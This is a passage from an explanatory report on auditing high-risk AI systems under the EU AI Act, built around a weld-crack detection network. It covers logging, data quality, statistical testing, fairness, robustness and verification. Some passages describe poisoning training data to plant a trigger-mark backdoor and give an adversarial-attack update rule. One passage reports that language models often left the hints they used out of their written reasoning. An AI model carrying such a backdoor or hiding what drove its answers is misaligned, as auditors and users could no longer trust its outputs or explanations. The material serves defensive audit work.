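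The Act specifies which events to record only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features. The appliedAI Institute therefore suggests starting from the risk analysis. For each risk, the provider would identify the situations that could lead to it and decide what to log. To make a missed crack traceable, the weld manufacturer should log the time, seam number, network version, score, threshold and decision for every image. To catch a dirty detector, it should also log the exposure values. If an inspector overrules the network, the log should also include the inspector's identity and verdict.

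Two draft standards would make logging more uniform. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German association for electrical engineering, describes EN 18229-1, a planned harmonised standard, and ISO/IEC 24970, which EN 18229-1 refers to. As of December 2025, the ISO/IEC draft called for logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Error records were to include the message, severity and recovery attempts. The draft did not specify a data format, so compliant logs could still look quite different, and an auditor would need to learn each format.

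As a simple check, an auditor can pick a delivered vessel at random and ask for the log entries of all its seams. If the manufacturer has also kept the images, the auditor can run one through the archived network and see whether it gives the logged score. A mismatch would suggest that the log, the image or the network is not the one the manufacturer claims.

For remote biometric identification, the Act's minimum log includes the input data that led to a match but not the data that led to none. This protects the privacy of passers-by, but it means an auditor can use the log to study false alarms but not missed persons. A weld log limited to flagged images would have less justification, because weld images don't raise the same privacy concern, and it would omit the cleared images, which contain all the dangerous errors.

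Log retention is another weak point. According to the appliedAI Institute, companies that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for a period appropriate to the intended use, and for at least six months. If a vessel bursts after three years, the documentation of the network will still exist, but the record of its decision on the faulty seam may be gone. Six months might be enough for a system whose errors show up within days, but a manufacturer of pressure vessels would have to keep the logs for years to meet the requirement of an appropriate period.

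### From a quality criterion to a metric

Dataset records let an auditor see what data the developers used, but not whether the data was good enough. Article 10 of the AI Act requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. BSI's QUAIDAL, the catalogue of 143 metrics and methods mentioned earlier, defines ten quality criteria and is meant to make such terms checkable. Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), a notice by a technology industry network, describes how the catalogue breaks abstract requirements into building blocks, then measures, then metrics and methods. BSI published the catalogue in July 2025 as a draft for comment, and the first version is also available in two machine-readable repositories. A provider that relies on it should record which version it used, because the contents may change after the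 consultation.

Take representativeness. The abstract requirement is that the data should realistically reflect the population for which the system is meant. As heise online reports, the measures include recording as many relevant characteristics as possible, covering rare combinations, deliberately weighting subgroups, and finding and reducing systematic imbalances. For the weld system, one relevant characteristic is steel thickness. A simple metric, chosen here for illustration and not taken from the catalogue, compares the share pₖ of each thickness class in production with its share qₖ in the training data:

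D = ½ · Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

| Thickness | Share in production | Share in training data |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 mm | 50% | 70% |
| 12 to 16 mm | 30% | 25% |
| 16 to 20 mm | 20% | 5% |

Here D = ½ · (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.20, so a fifth of the training images would have to come from a different class for the shares to match. An auditor can recompute D from the dataset record.

Even a perfect score would not show that the training set has enough cracked examples. If the set has 10,000 images and 1% of them show cracks, the thickest class contributes about five cracked examples. Matching production exactly would raise this to 20, which is still very few. The manufacturer would do better to collect many more images of cracked thick steel, even though this could push the training data further from the mix in production. Representativeness includes both reflecting the population and covering rare cases,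 and these aims can conflict, so the provider has to explain which one its metric measures.

Standards bodies are developing other catalogues. *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a report from the European standards organisation ETSI, defines 18 metrics. According to Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, the report includes a formula for each metric, and one group of metrics covers whether documentation allows users to trace data back to its source. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, announces a European standard, prEN 18284, with metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

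### How complete real documentation is

Researchers proposed structured records of this kind well before the AI Act. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets", which describe how a dataset was created and what it is suitable for. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents on a model's purpose, performance and limits. The word "datasheets" also appears in Annex IV of the Act.

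Most studies of how well developers complete documentation draw on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards there. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and only about 20% discussed interpretability. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined machine-readable parts lists generated for Hugging Face models. The lists often lacked information on datasets, limitations and safety, and only 19 had an entry for energy consumption.

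*AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that dataset cards were considerably more complete than model cards. Cards for language models, which made up 88% of the model cards, were the least complete. Unlike the *Atlas*, it found almost no information on performance metrics. The two studies used different samples and scoring methods, so an overall "completeness" percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the sample and method behind it. Both found that developers describe the technology more readily than its risks.

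These studies do not show how complete the files of providers of high-risk systems are. Many people who upload models to Hugging Face have no legal obligation to document them, and usually only the provider, the authorities and the auditors see Annex IV files. The studies do suggest that an auditor should look first at limitations, unsuitable uses and the origin of the data.

### What a complete file cannot prove

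Good records do not guarantee a good system, as BSI's traffic-sign test showed. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) examined how documentation relates to performance in 500 Hugging Face models. Models with more complete model cards performed slightly better, but the correlation was weak, and the study concluded that documentation alone is not a reliable indicator of performance.

Fields can also be filled in without containing useful information. The study of parts lists warns that checking only whether a description is present overstates its quality. This problem will probably grow, because software can now write the documentation. *AdaQE-CG* and the tool in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) both generate cards. Such tools may save developers a lot of tedious work. But if a language model can write a plausible paragraph on limitations, a complete card is no longer much evidence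 that anyone has looked for them.

An auditor therefore has to check entries against the things they describe. In the weld example, this could mean drawing 60 training images at random and tracing each back to its seam, its X-ray machine and the person who labelled it. If 5% of the records were broken, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. An unbroken record shows only where a label came from, so someone still has to look at the weld to find out whether the label is correct.

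### Building on another company's model

If the manufacturer adapted a general image model from a supplier that does not disclose its training data, the auditor can trace version 2.3 back only to the day the manufacturer obtained the model.

Annex IV still requires the manufacturer to describe how it used, integrated or modified the pre-trained model. AESIA adds that the file should give the model's exact version, the reasons for choosing it, the measures against its drawbacks, and whether its supplier developed it with high-risk uses in mind. The manufacturer can supply all of this without knowing the training data.

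The manufacturer depends on its supplier for the rest. Article 25 of the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider of a high-risk system needs to comply. The 2026 amendment adds AI models to this rule by name and makes breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The rule strengthens the manufacturer's position but does not list the documents a supplier must hand over, and a firm that makes pressure vessels has little bargaining power over a large AI company.

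A different rule applies when a company turns someone else's finished system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to screen job applicants. The original provider must then supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. It doesn't have these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may therefore leave the new provider without the records it needs, so it should read those terms before building.

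Testing can close some gaps. The auditor cannot rule out that the supplier trained its model on published X-ray images, so a test on such images might overstate the system's performance. Images that the plant took after the model's release avoid this problem, provided that the supplier cannot change the model unnoticed. The manufacturer should therefore keep its own copy of the model or, if the model runs on the supplier's computers, insist on a fixed version and log that version with every decision.

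Testing on fresh images, however, would not reveal poisoned training data. An attacker could have altered the data so that the model overlooks cracks whenever a certain mark appears in the picture, and ordinary test images would not contain that mark. To rule this out, the manufacturer would need the supplier's records, if the supplier kept any. If the manufacturer cannot get them, it should record the possibility as unresolved in its risk file.

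## Testing performance with statistical guarantees

Records can show which images the testers used, but not how much the certifier can conclude from the result about the welds the plant will make next year. Suppose the weld manufacturer replaces the overlapping images with new ones, and the network again flags 396 of 400 cracked sections, exactly the required 99%. A network that misses 2% of all cracks, twice the permitted share, would still flag at least 396 of 400 in about one test in ten.

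### What a benchmark score leaves open

Developers often report a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases that many teams share. The score helps in choosing a model but, as with foundation models, cannot replace testing the application.

The mix of test cases may differ from the mix in actual use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another takes 100 cats and 900 dogs and gets 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy in use would be

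(4/7) · 95% + (3/7) · 85% = 90.7%

If the contract required 90%, one tester would pass the system and the other would fail it, though both measured correctly. Testing more images in the same proportions would not resolve the disagreement, but weighting the results by the real proportions would. Poretschkin and colleagues require providers to document that their test data cover the application domain, in numbers where possible. This guards against gaps in the data but would not have prevented the disagreement, because both of Wiesbrock's testers had covered cats and dogs.

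A score can also be too high because information about the test cases has leaked into training. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes a well-known case in which researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia using 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They split the images at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation, so the same patients appeared in both parts. The network learned to recognise features of individual patients. When the researchers later kept all of each patient's images in the same part, performance fell.

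Leakage can occur even without shared patients or seams. If recordings of one bird species come from a website that compresses its audio and those of another species come from a website that doesn't, a network can learn to tell the species apart by file format. It will then do well on test recordings from the same two websites but fail when used in the forest.

### Domain, threshold, sample, test

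In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) proposed a remedy in which the provider defines the application domain statistically and derives minimum performance from the risks. A tester then draws independent test data from that domain and checks whether the results are good enough to rule out luck. This method became the core of an audit catalogue that the inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA develops with Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg.

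The statistical definition of an application domain has to describe the intended use, the technical requirements for inputs, and a procedure for drawing random samples. Ordinary descriptions lack the sampling procedure, and Schweighofer and colleagues show why it matters with a system that finds scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of which are blue and 20% red. If testers pick parts at random, the system can reach 80% accuracy by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If they pick equal numbers of each colour, 80% accuracy overall means at least 60% on the red parts. Both procedures are valid, but readers need to know which one the testers used to interpret the 80%.

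For the weld system, the manufacturer might choose sections from each day's production by random number, regardless of their X-ray images, and cut them open. If the manufacturer instead collected only the cracks its inspectors had already found, the cracks that hardly show on an X-ray would be missing from the test, and the network would look better than it is.

Because the definition is a text, people may read it differently. Schweighofer and colleagues use a legal idea to settle its meaning, which is how an "average informed user" would understand it. Wiesbrock prefers to describe the domain as a statistical model that gives each combination of conditions a probability, so that a computer can draw test cases from it. This is more exact, but someone has to supply the probabilities, and wrong ones will distort the result. Aviation seems to be moving towards a statistical approach too. According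 to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency EASA plans to treat data as representative if they follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs, and it expects statistical tests of whether they do.

The minimum performance comes from the risk analysis, as the weld system's 99% did. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't give a number. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) expect the planned harmonised standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-2, to leave the thresholds largely to providers as well. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the domain before anyone tests.

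Nessler and colleagues are strictest about the test data. Testers should draw them at random after training has ended, and no information about them may reach the training process, whether through correlations with the training data or through what the engineers know. This rules out a permanent official test set for certification, because providers would have a strong incentive to find out what was in it.

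The last step is a hypothesis test. The auditor assumes that the system is not good enough and rejects that assumption only if the results would be very unlikely under it. Schweighofer and colleagues give an example with a required accuracy of 90% and an observed accuracy of 94%. With 94 correct answers out of 100, the system does not pass, because a system with a true accuracy of 90% would do at least this well 11.7% of the time. With 188 out of 200, which is also 94%, that probability drops to 3.2%, below the usual limit of 5%, so the system passes.

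### How many cracked welds the test needs

If a network misses a share p of all cracks, and the test images are independent of each other, the probability that it finds all n cracks in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of p or more with confidence 1 − α, this probability must not exceed α, which gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

To show a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs n = 299 cracked sections and a network that flags every one. For a miss rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. As a rule of thumb, n is about 3/p. The 95% describes the test procedure rather than the individual network, and means that at most one in twenty networks with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass.

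If the auditor allows up to k misses, n has to be large enough that

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ α

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. With one miss allowed, n rises to 473, and with four to 913. The manufacturer's four misses in 400 only support the claim that the network misses less than about 2.3% of cracks.

The same formula can predict a system's chance of passing the test before anyone runs it, given the system's true miss rate or a guess at it. *Available Guardrails* (2026) develops this use.

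| Misses allowed | Cracked sections needed | Chance of passing if the network misses 0.5% | Chance of passing if it misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 4 | 913 | 52% | over 99% |

A network twice as good as required would fail the smallest test almost four times out of five. A failed test may therefore show only that the sample was too small for a system so close to the limit, not that the system is bad. Providers can improve their chance of passing with more data or a much better network, but they have to decide on n and k before they see the results.

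Crack inspection has long used this arithmetic. *Data Points*, a column from the standards organisation ASTM, describes a test for human inspectors in the aerospace industry. An inspector who finds 29 out of 29 cracks of a given size has shown a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, and the formula above also gives 29. The weld network's limit on misses is ten times stricter, so its test needs about ten times as many cracks.

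Cracked sections are hard to obtain. The plant produces about 200 a year among 20,000 sections, so to find 299 by random sampling, it would have to cut open almost 30,000 sections, or a year and a half of production. It could instead weld test pieces with deliberate cracks, much as NASA has inspectors demonstrate their skill on flawed specimens. But the guarantee would then apply only to cracks like those in the test pieces, and the manufacturer would have to show that real cracks are no harder to detect. Nessler and colleagues accept artificial samples in part, provided that a precise mathematical argument supports their use in each case. Sound sections are easy to obtain. If the network is tested on 1,000 of them, it meets the 5% limit on false alarms if it raises no more than 38.

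### A separate guarantee for each material

Suppose the manufacturer extends the application domain from carbon steel to five materials, and the rarest accounts for 5% of the cracks. In a test with 299 cracked sections, about 15 would be of this material. A network that missed 10% of the cracks in this material and none in the other four would pass about one time in five. The certificate would be correct, since the network misses only 0.5% of cracks overall, but it would mislead a customer who buys only vessels made of the rare material, for which the miss rate is 10%.

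The remedy is a separate claim for each material, which is expensive.

| Claim | Cracked sections needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| Below 1% for all materials together | 299 |
| Below 1% for each material, with a 5% risk of error per claim | 5 × 299 = 1,495 |
| Below 1% for each material, with a 5% risk that any of the five claims is wrong | 5 × 459 = 2,295 |

In the last row, each of the five tests has an error risk of only 1%, so their combined risk is at most 5%. This is called the Bonferroni correction. It is not the main burden, because n grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims. In an example from *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026), showing an error rate below 10% at 90% confidence takes 22 error-free cases for a single claim and 71 per claim for 160 simultaneous claims. If the claims have a natural order that the testers fix beforehand,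 42 per claim are enough.

Needing a separate sample for every group is a bigger problem. The rarest material supplies only ten of the 200 cracked sections a year, so collecting 299 would take about 30 years. Passing also becomes harder. Even a network that misses one crack in a thousand would have about a 10% chance of getting through all five of the larger tests without a miss. The manufacturer might do better to leave the rare material out of the application domain and send images of it to an inspector.

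### Fairness as performance by group

The same calculation applies when the groups are people. Under Annex IV of the AI Act, providers must already state the system's accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom they intend to use it. Nessler and colleagues insist that auditors test the finished model for fairness, because a balanced training set does not guarantee balanced results. They also call rules on the composition of training data futile. That seems too strong, since a group's near absence from the training data is an obvious warning sign, but they are right that only a test can show how the model treats that group.

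The data for such a test often does not exist. When Autischer and colleagues began work on their emotion recogniser, the datasets contained too little information on ethnicity and age for a fairness assessment. The improved version reached an accuracy of about 68%. At that level, testers need some 670 images per group to estimate the accuracy gap between two groups to within five percentage points either way. Covering every combination of five ethnic groups, four age bands and two sexes would take almost 27,000 images. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that developers tend to compromise by getting the share of each attribute right but not the shares of the combinations. A system can then appear to perform well for women and for Black patients while performing badly for Black women.

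Testers also have to decide what should be equal across groups. Schweighofer and colleagues describe several common definitions of fairness. For a program that screens job applicants, statistical parity means that it invites the same share of applicants from each group. Equal opportunity means that it invites the same share of the suitable applicants in each group. Equalised odds adds that it must also invite the same share of the unsuitable applicants in each group.

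These definitions can conflict. Let s be the share of suitable applicants in a group, t the share of suitable applicants whom the program invites, and f the share of unsuitable ones. It then invites t · s + f · (1 − s) of the group. Under equalised odds, t and f are the same for groups A and B, so statistical parity would also require

(t − f) · (s_A − s_B) = 0

If the groups differ in s, this holds only when t = f, meaning the program invites suitable and unsuitable applicants at the same rate and is therefore useless.

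Equal opportunity is easier to combine with parity, but the combination can be unfair to unsuitable applicants in one group. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A are suitable and 30 of 100 in group B. The program could invite all 90 of them plus 30 unsuitable applicants from group B. Both groups would then get 60 invitations, but unsuitable applicants would have a chance only in group B.

Testing cannot show which definition is right. Schweighofer and colleagues require the provider to choose one that suits the application, justify it and set limits before the test, as with any other performance requirement. An auditor should also ask who decided which applicants were suitable. If those judgements come from past hiring decisions, a program can pass a test of equal opportunity by reproducing earlier recruiters' prejudices.

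### Mistakes that auditors found

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes found in TÜV AUSTRIA's audits of several systems in production. Many began with the application domain. The developers of one system for use across Europe had trained and tested it only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Other developers had not specified the recording equipment. Some had simulated certain operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting real pictures, so neither training nor testing included the real conditions.

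Leakage was another recurrent problem. Developers put nearly identical frames from the same video into both the training and the test set. They also normalised the data, removed outliers or selected features before splitting the dataset, which lets information about the test cases influence training. An auditor can find this second mistake by checking the order of the steps in the code.

Some test sets were too small for confident conclusions, and some developers had skipped the statistical test or based it on wrong assumptions. Others reported only accuracy, although false positives and false negatives carried different risks. Developers also tended to inspect cases that the model got right. In some projects, analysing unusual cases had revealed systematic weaknesses, but the team ignored them because the overall score looked good enough. Under-represented groups were missing from datasets,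 and some providers could not detect drift once the system was in use.

The list does not give the number of systems the auditors examined or how often each mistake occurred, so it cannot show how common the mistakes are. But companies that volunteer for an audit are probably more careful than most, and these are basic errors.

### Where the guarantee ends

Even a flawless test supports a claim only about the domain the samples came from. If the plant buys a third X-ray machine, an auditor can infer little about its images from the 299 cracks. Chatbots are even harder to test. Nessler and colleagues think testers can sample typical opening questions and measure how well a chatbot answers them. But users who don't like an answer rephrase the question until they get what they want, and testers cannot predict from a random sample of questions what a determined user will eventually get.

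The formula also assumes independent samples. Cracks often come in clusters, for instance from one badly adjusted welding machine, and a network that finds one crack in a cluster will probably find the others. Suppose 300 cracked sections come from 60 vessels, five from each, and the results within a vessel have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction gives the effective sample size:

300 / (1 + (5 − 1) · 0.5) = 100

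With no misses, the manufacturer could then claim a miss rate below about 3%, not 1%. Several photographs of one patient's moles cause the same problem. Auditors should therefore ask how many vessels or patients a test set contains, as well as how many images.

This kind of test is impractical for rare and severe failures. Levy and Perl cite aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Aviation meets the requirement by other means, including strict development rules. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* notes that one inspection with a 90% detection rate may supply only one of the nine powers of ten needed to reach one in a billion. The weld plant also relies on a second barrier, the pressure test. Without it,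 the network would have to flag 99.8% of cracks, and to show this the manufacturer would have to test the network on 1,497 cracks with no misses.

Some methods need fewer samples because they make stronger assumptions. For small disturbances of an input, Levy and Perl recommend a method that measures how confident the network was in its highest-scoring wrong answer, fits a normal distribution to these values and calculates how often one would exceed a limit. It can therefore estimate the probability of failures that never occurred in the test. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the distribution fits, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption does not hold for every kind of input.

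Finally, reusing a test set on successive versions raises the chance that an inadequate one passes. If a manufacturer tests 20 inadequate versions, each with a 5% risk of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes can reach 64%. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) reports a simulation with 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than permitted. When any candidate that passed an uncorrected test could go into service, one did so in 97.5% of runs. With a Bonferroni correction, the figure was 3.0%. The simulation treated the candidates' results as independent, but successive versions of one network resemble each other, so the increase in risk should be smaller in practice. A developer can avoid most of this increase by choosing the best version on separate data and testing only that one.

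For models that providers retrain regularly, Schweighofer and colleagues suggest dividing the 5% among the planned versions in advance. The weld manufacturer could assign 3% to the first version and 1% to each of the next two. To pass, the first version would have to detect every crack in a test of 349 cracked sections. If it passes, its 3% is added to the second version's 1%, and the second version needs 321 sections. If it fails, the second version has only its own 1% and needs 459.

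This correction only limits the chance that a system passes by luck. If the developers look at the cracks that the first version missed and add similar images to the training data, the test set has become part of development, and no statistical correction can make it a valid test of the new version. The manufacturer then has to find several hundred new cracks for the next test.

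## Testing robustness, security and explanations

The weld network's statistical test used sections from ordinary production. A perfect result is weak evidence that the network works when the X-ray detector is dirty, and no evidence that it works when a subcontractor manipulates images to get bad seams accepted. Berghoff and colleagues rated robustness, security and interpretability as lagging in 2022, and auditors still find it harder to turn research methods into procedures for these aspects than for records or average performance.

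### Natural variation and deliberate manipulation

Lighting, sensor noise and dirt change a system's inputs by accident, while an attacker changes them on purpose or tampers with the training data. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* asks auditors to state which kinds of change they cover, because evidence of robustness to one kind does not show robustness to another. For example, BSI's traffic-sign network performed far worse on manipulated images than in heavy rain.

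An average error rate is meaningful when conditions vary naturally. If the weld network misses 5% of cracks when the detector is dirty, and 2% of cracked sections pass under a dirty detector, these misses account for 0.1 percentage points of the overall miss rate. The same calculation doesn't work for attacks, because the attacker chooses the conditions. A subcontractor who finds one exposure setting that hides cracks will use it on every doubtful seam.

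Auditors therefore have to look for the worst case within a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. The subcontractor can change the exposure and angle of the X-ray but cannot edit individual pixels, whereas a hacker inside the plant's computer network can. A test against one attacker may provide no evidence that the system can withstand the other.

To test the effect of tampering with training data, the manufacturer could retrain the network with 1% of the cracked images deliberately labelled as sound and measure how many more cracks it misses. This shows how much damage someone with access to the labels could do. It does not detect actual tampering, so the auditor still depends on records of where the data came from.

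### Attacks as tests

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error. The usual attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to increase the error. In each step it changes every pixel value slightly in the harmful direction:

x ← x + η · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is the error, ∇ₓL is how the error changes with each pixel, and η is the step size. If a pixel has moved further from its original value than the threat model allows, the attack moves it back to the limit. The attack repeats these steps many times from different random starting points.

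When an attack succeeds, the auditor has an image that anyone can use to reproduce the network's failure, but an attack may find nothing only because it was too weak. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a yearly contest between tools that look for such failures or prove that none exist. In one set of tasks, the designers had hidden failures from standard attacks. The tool α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, and PyRAT found seven.

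An auditor should therefore use several kinds of attack and report their settings and the number of steps and restarts, because a finding of no failures is hard to interpret without these details.

### What formal verification proves

Formal verification can show that no failure exists, but only within a region defined in advance. For a given image, the region usually contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a chosen limit ε. The verification tool tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for all of them.

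A verification tool tries to prove that a network meets a requirement by calculating limits on what the network can output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example of why this is difficult. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. A network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and then z = y₁ + y₂. Since x₂ cancels out, z equals 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. A simple tool that tracks the range of each number separately finds that y₁ and y₂ both lie between −2 and 2, and calculates that z lies between −4 and 4. If the requirement is that z stays below 3, the network meets it, but this tool cannot prove it and returns "unknown".

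Better methods track how the numbers depend on each other. If that is not enough, they split the region into parts and examine each one. With unlimited time, this settles the question, but in the worst case the number of parts grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The competition gives a fair picture of what is feasible. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tools run on hardware of equal cost and that participants choose their settings before they see the final test sets. In 2026, when α,β-CROWN won, the tools had at most six hours for each set of tasks, and most ran on a computer with a single 24-gigabyte graphics processor.

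| Network | Size | Property to prove | Result of α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 parameters | Correct turn advice in defined flight situations | 139 proved, 47 refuted, none open |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Same sign after small changes to all pixels | None proved, 36 refuted, 9 open |
| Small vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | Same answer after changes of 1/255 per pixel value | 123 proved, 77 open |
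| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | Same answer after changes to between one and all pixels | 18 proved, none open |
| Recognition of objects in a room | 4 or 6 layers | Same answer after tiny camera movements | 93 proved, 6 refuted, 1 open |

Formal verification is already a usable audit method for small control networks. One collision-avoidance network has five inputs that describe the positions and movements of aircraft, so engineers can state requirements in those terms. When researchers first checked these requirements, some checks took days and others never finished. The best tools now complete each check within about two minutes.

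Results for images are much narrower. Each of the 18 proofs for VGG-16 covers only one picture and very small changes to it. The camera movements in the room task were around a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a camera on a vibrating machine would move. Ladner and colleagues also note that researchers have given less attention to changes that occur in practice than to artificial limits on pixel values.

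Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, one network trained for provable robustness classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the tool could also prove that changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value would not alter the correct answer. With a limit of 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and the tool could prove robustness for 35.5%. In tests of six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempted proofs reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer, which took almost 35 days of computing time in total.

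Memory is another constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two graphics processors and roughly halved the memory each one needed, but the calculated limits became much too loose for deeper networks. A second method left these limits unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39%.

Even a completed proof can be wrong, because verification tools contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-place tool and one for the winner. Vibecheck, in second place, had none, although an AI wrote its code. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, 77 more than the winner. Nobody can tell from the competition whether ACT was better or mistaken, because the designers had removed the tasks for which they found a counterexample.

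Rounding is another reason to doubt a proof. Many tools treat the network's calculations as exact, but the installed network rounds its numbers, so an answer close to a limit can differ between computers. An auditor who receives a proof should ask for a second tool to confirm it and for tests on the software and hardware that the plant uses. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

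### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a robustness guarantee for networks too large to verify. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard form of this guarantee in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent answer. The method needs only the network's answers, so it works regardless of the network's size and inner structure.

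Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ = 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and 90% of the noisy copies get the answer "crack". If an attacker changes the image, the noisy copies shift with it, but many of the new copies could equally have come from the original image. After a shift of distance δ, the share of "crack" answers is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − δ/σ)

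where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For δ = 0.3 this gives 75%. The majority is safe until the share reaches 50%. If pA is the probability of the most frequent answer and pB that of the runner-up, the general formula for the safe distance is

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With two classes, pB is 0.1, so R = 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

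Nobody knows pA exactly, so the tester has to use a confidence bound. If 66 noisy copies all get the same answer, pA is at least 0.9 with 99.9% confidence. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to about 1.9, which is three times the radius with 66 copies but requires testing 1,500 times as many.

The radius measures distance as the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixels, which often has little to do with what matters in a weld. Brightening every pixel of a 224 by 224 grey image by 1/255 would go unnoticed, but it moves the image by 224/255, or 0.88, which is outside the guarantee. A faint crack that covers 40 pixels and darkens each by 0.1 accounts for a distance of only 0.63. Erasing that crack would keep the image within the radius, so the guarantee would require the same answer for the seam with and without the crack.

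The guarantee also applies only to the version that adds noise and takes a vote. An auditor has to check that the plant runs this version and repeat the missed-crack test on it, because the noise can hide fine cracks. Smoothing may be useful against a hacker who makes small changes to pixels. For dirt or wrong exposure, testing with real images that have these faults is more informative.

### Testing an explanation

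When a network fails, an auditor wants to know why and whether the same fault will cause other failures. Suppose a plant uses an older X-ray machine mainly for repaired seams, which crack more often, and this machine prints a small "R" on each image. The network may have learned to look for the letter. It would then do well on test images from the same plant but fail once the plant replaced the machine.

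A common explanation method colours the parts of the image that most influenced the answer. If it highlights the "R", the auditor has reason to suspect that the network relies on that letter, and can test this. But the coloured map is itself calculated, and it can look convincing without reflecting what the network does.

Researchers can test this faithfulness in several ways. They can cover the highlighted area and check whether the network's score changes more than when they cover a random area of the same size. However, covered images look unnatural, which may itself change the score. In the weld example, a cleaner test would be to print an "R" on images of sound seams. If the network then reports cracks, the letter is a cause. Researchers can also train a network with a deliberate shortcut and check whether the explanation method finds it.

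Another test replaces the network's trained parameters with random numbers. An explanation of what the network has learned should then change completely. When Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018, the maps from some popular methods hardly changed, so those maps could not have shown much about what the network had learned.

Language models can explain their answers in words, but these explanations need testing too. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both and may have different rates, but an auditor can repeat the experiment on any model that displays its reasoning.

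*Actionable Meta-Requirements* therefore advises auditors to use explanations where they help answer a specific question, but not to accept them as proof of what caused a failure. Proving the cause requires an experiment like the one with the printed letter.

### Language models and agents

Unlike the weld network, which receives one kind of image and gives one of two answers, a chatbot accepts any text and can answer the same question differently each time. There is often no single correct answer to compare its output with. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) therefore starts from six kinds of risk and assigns tests to each. The framework draws on published research and on experience with one product, an assistant in software for clinical studies.

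| Risk | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | The assistant gives the wrong dates for a patient's visits | Questions with answers checked by experts |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | A user asks it to recommend a treatment | Requests that it should refuse |
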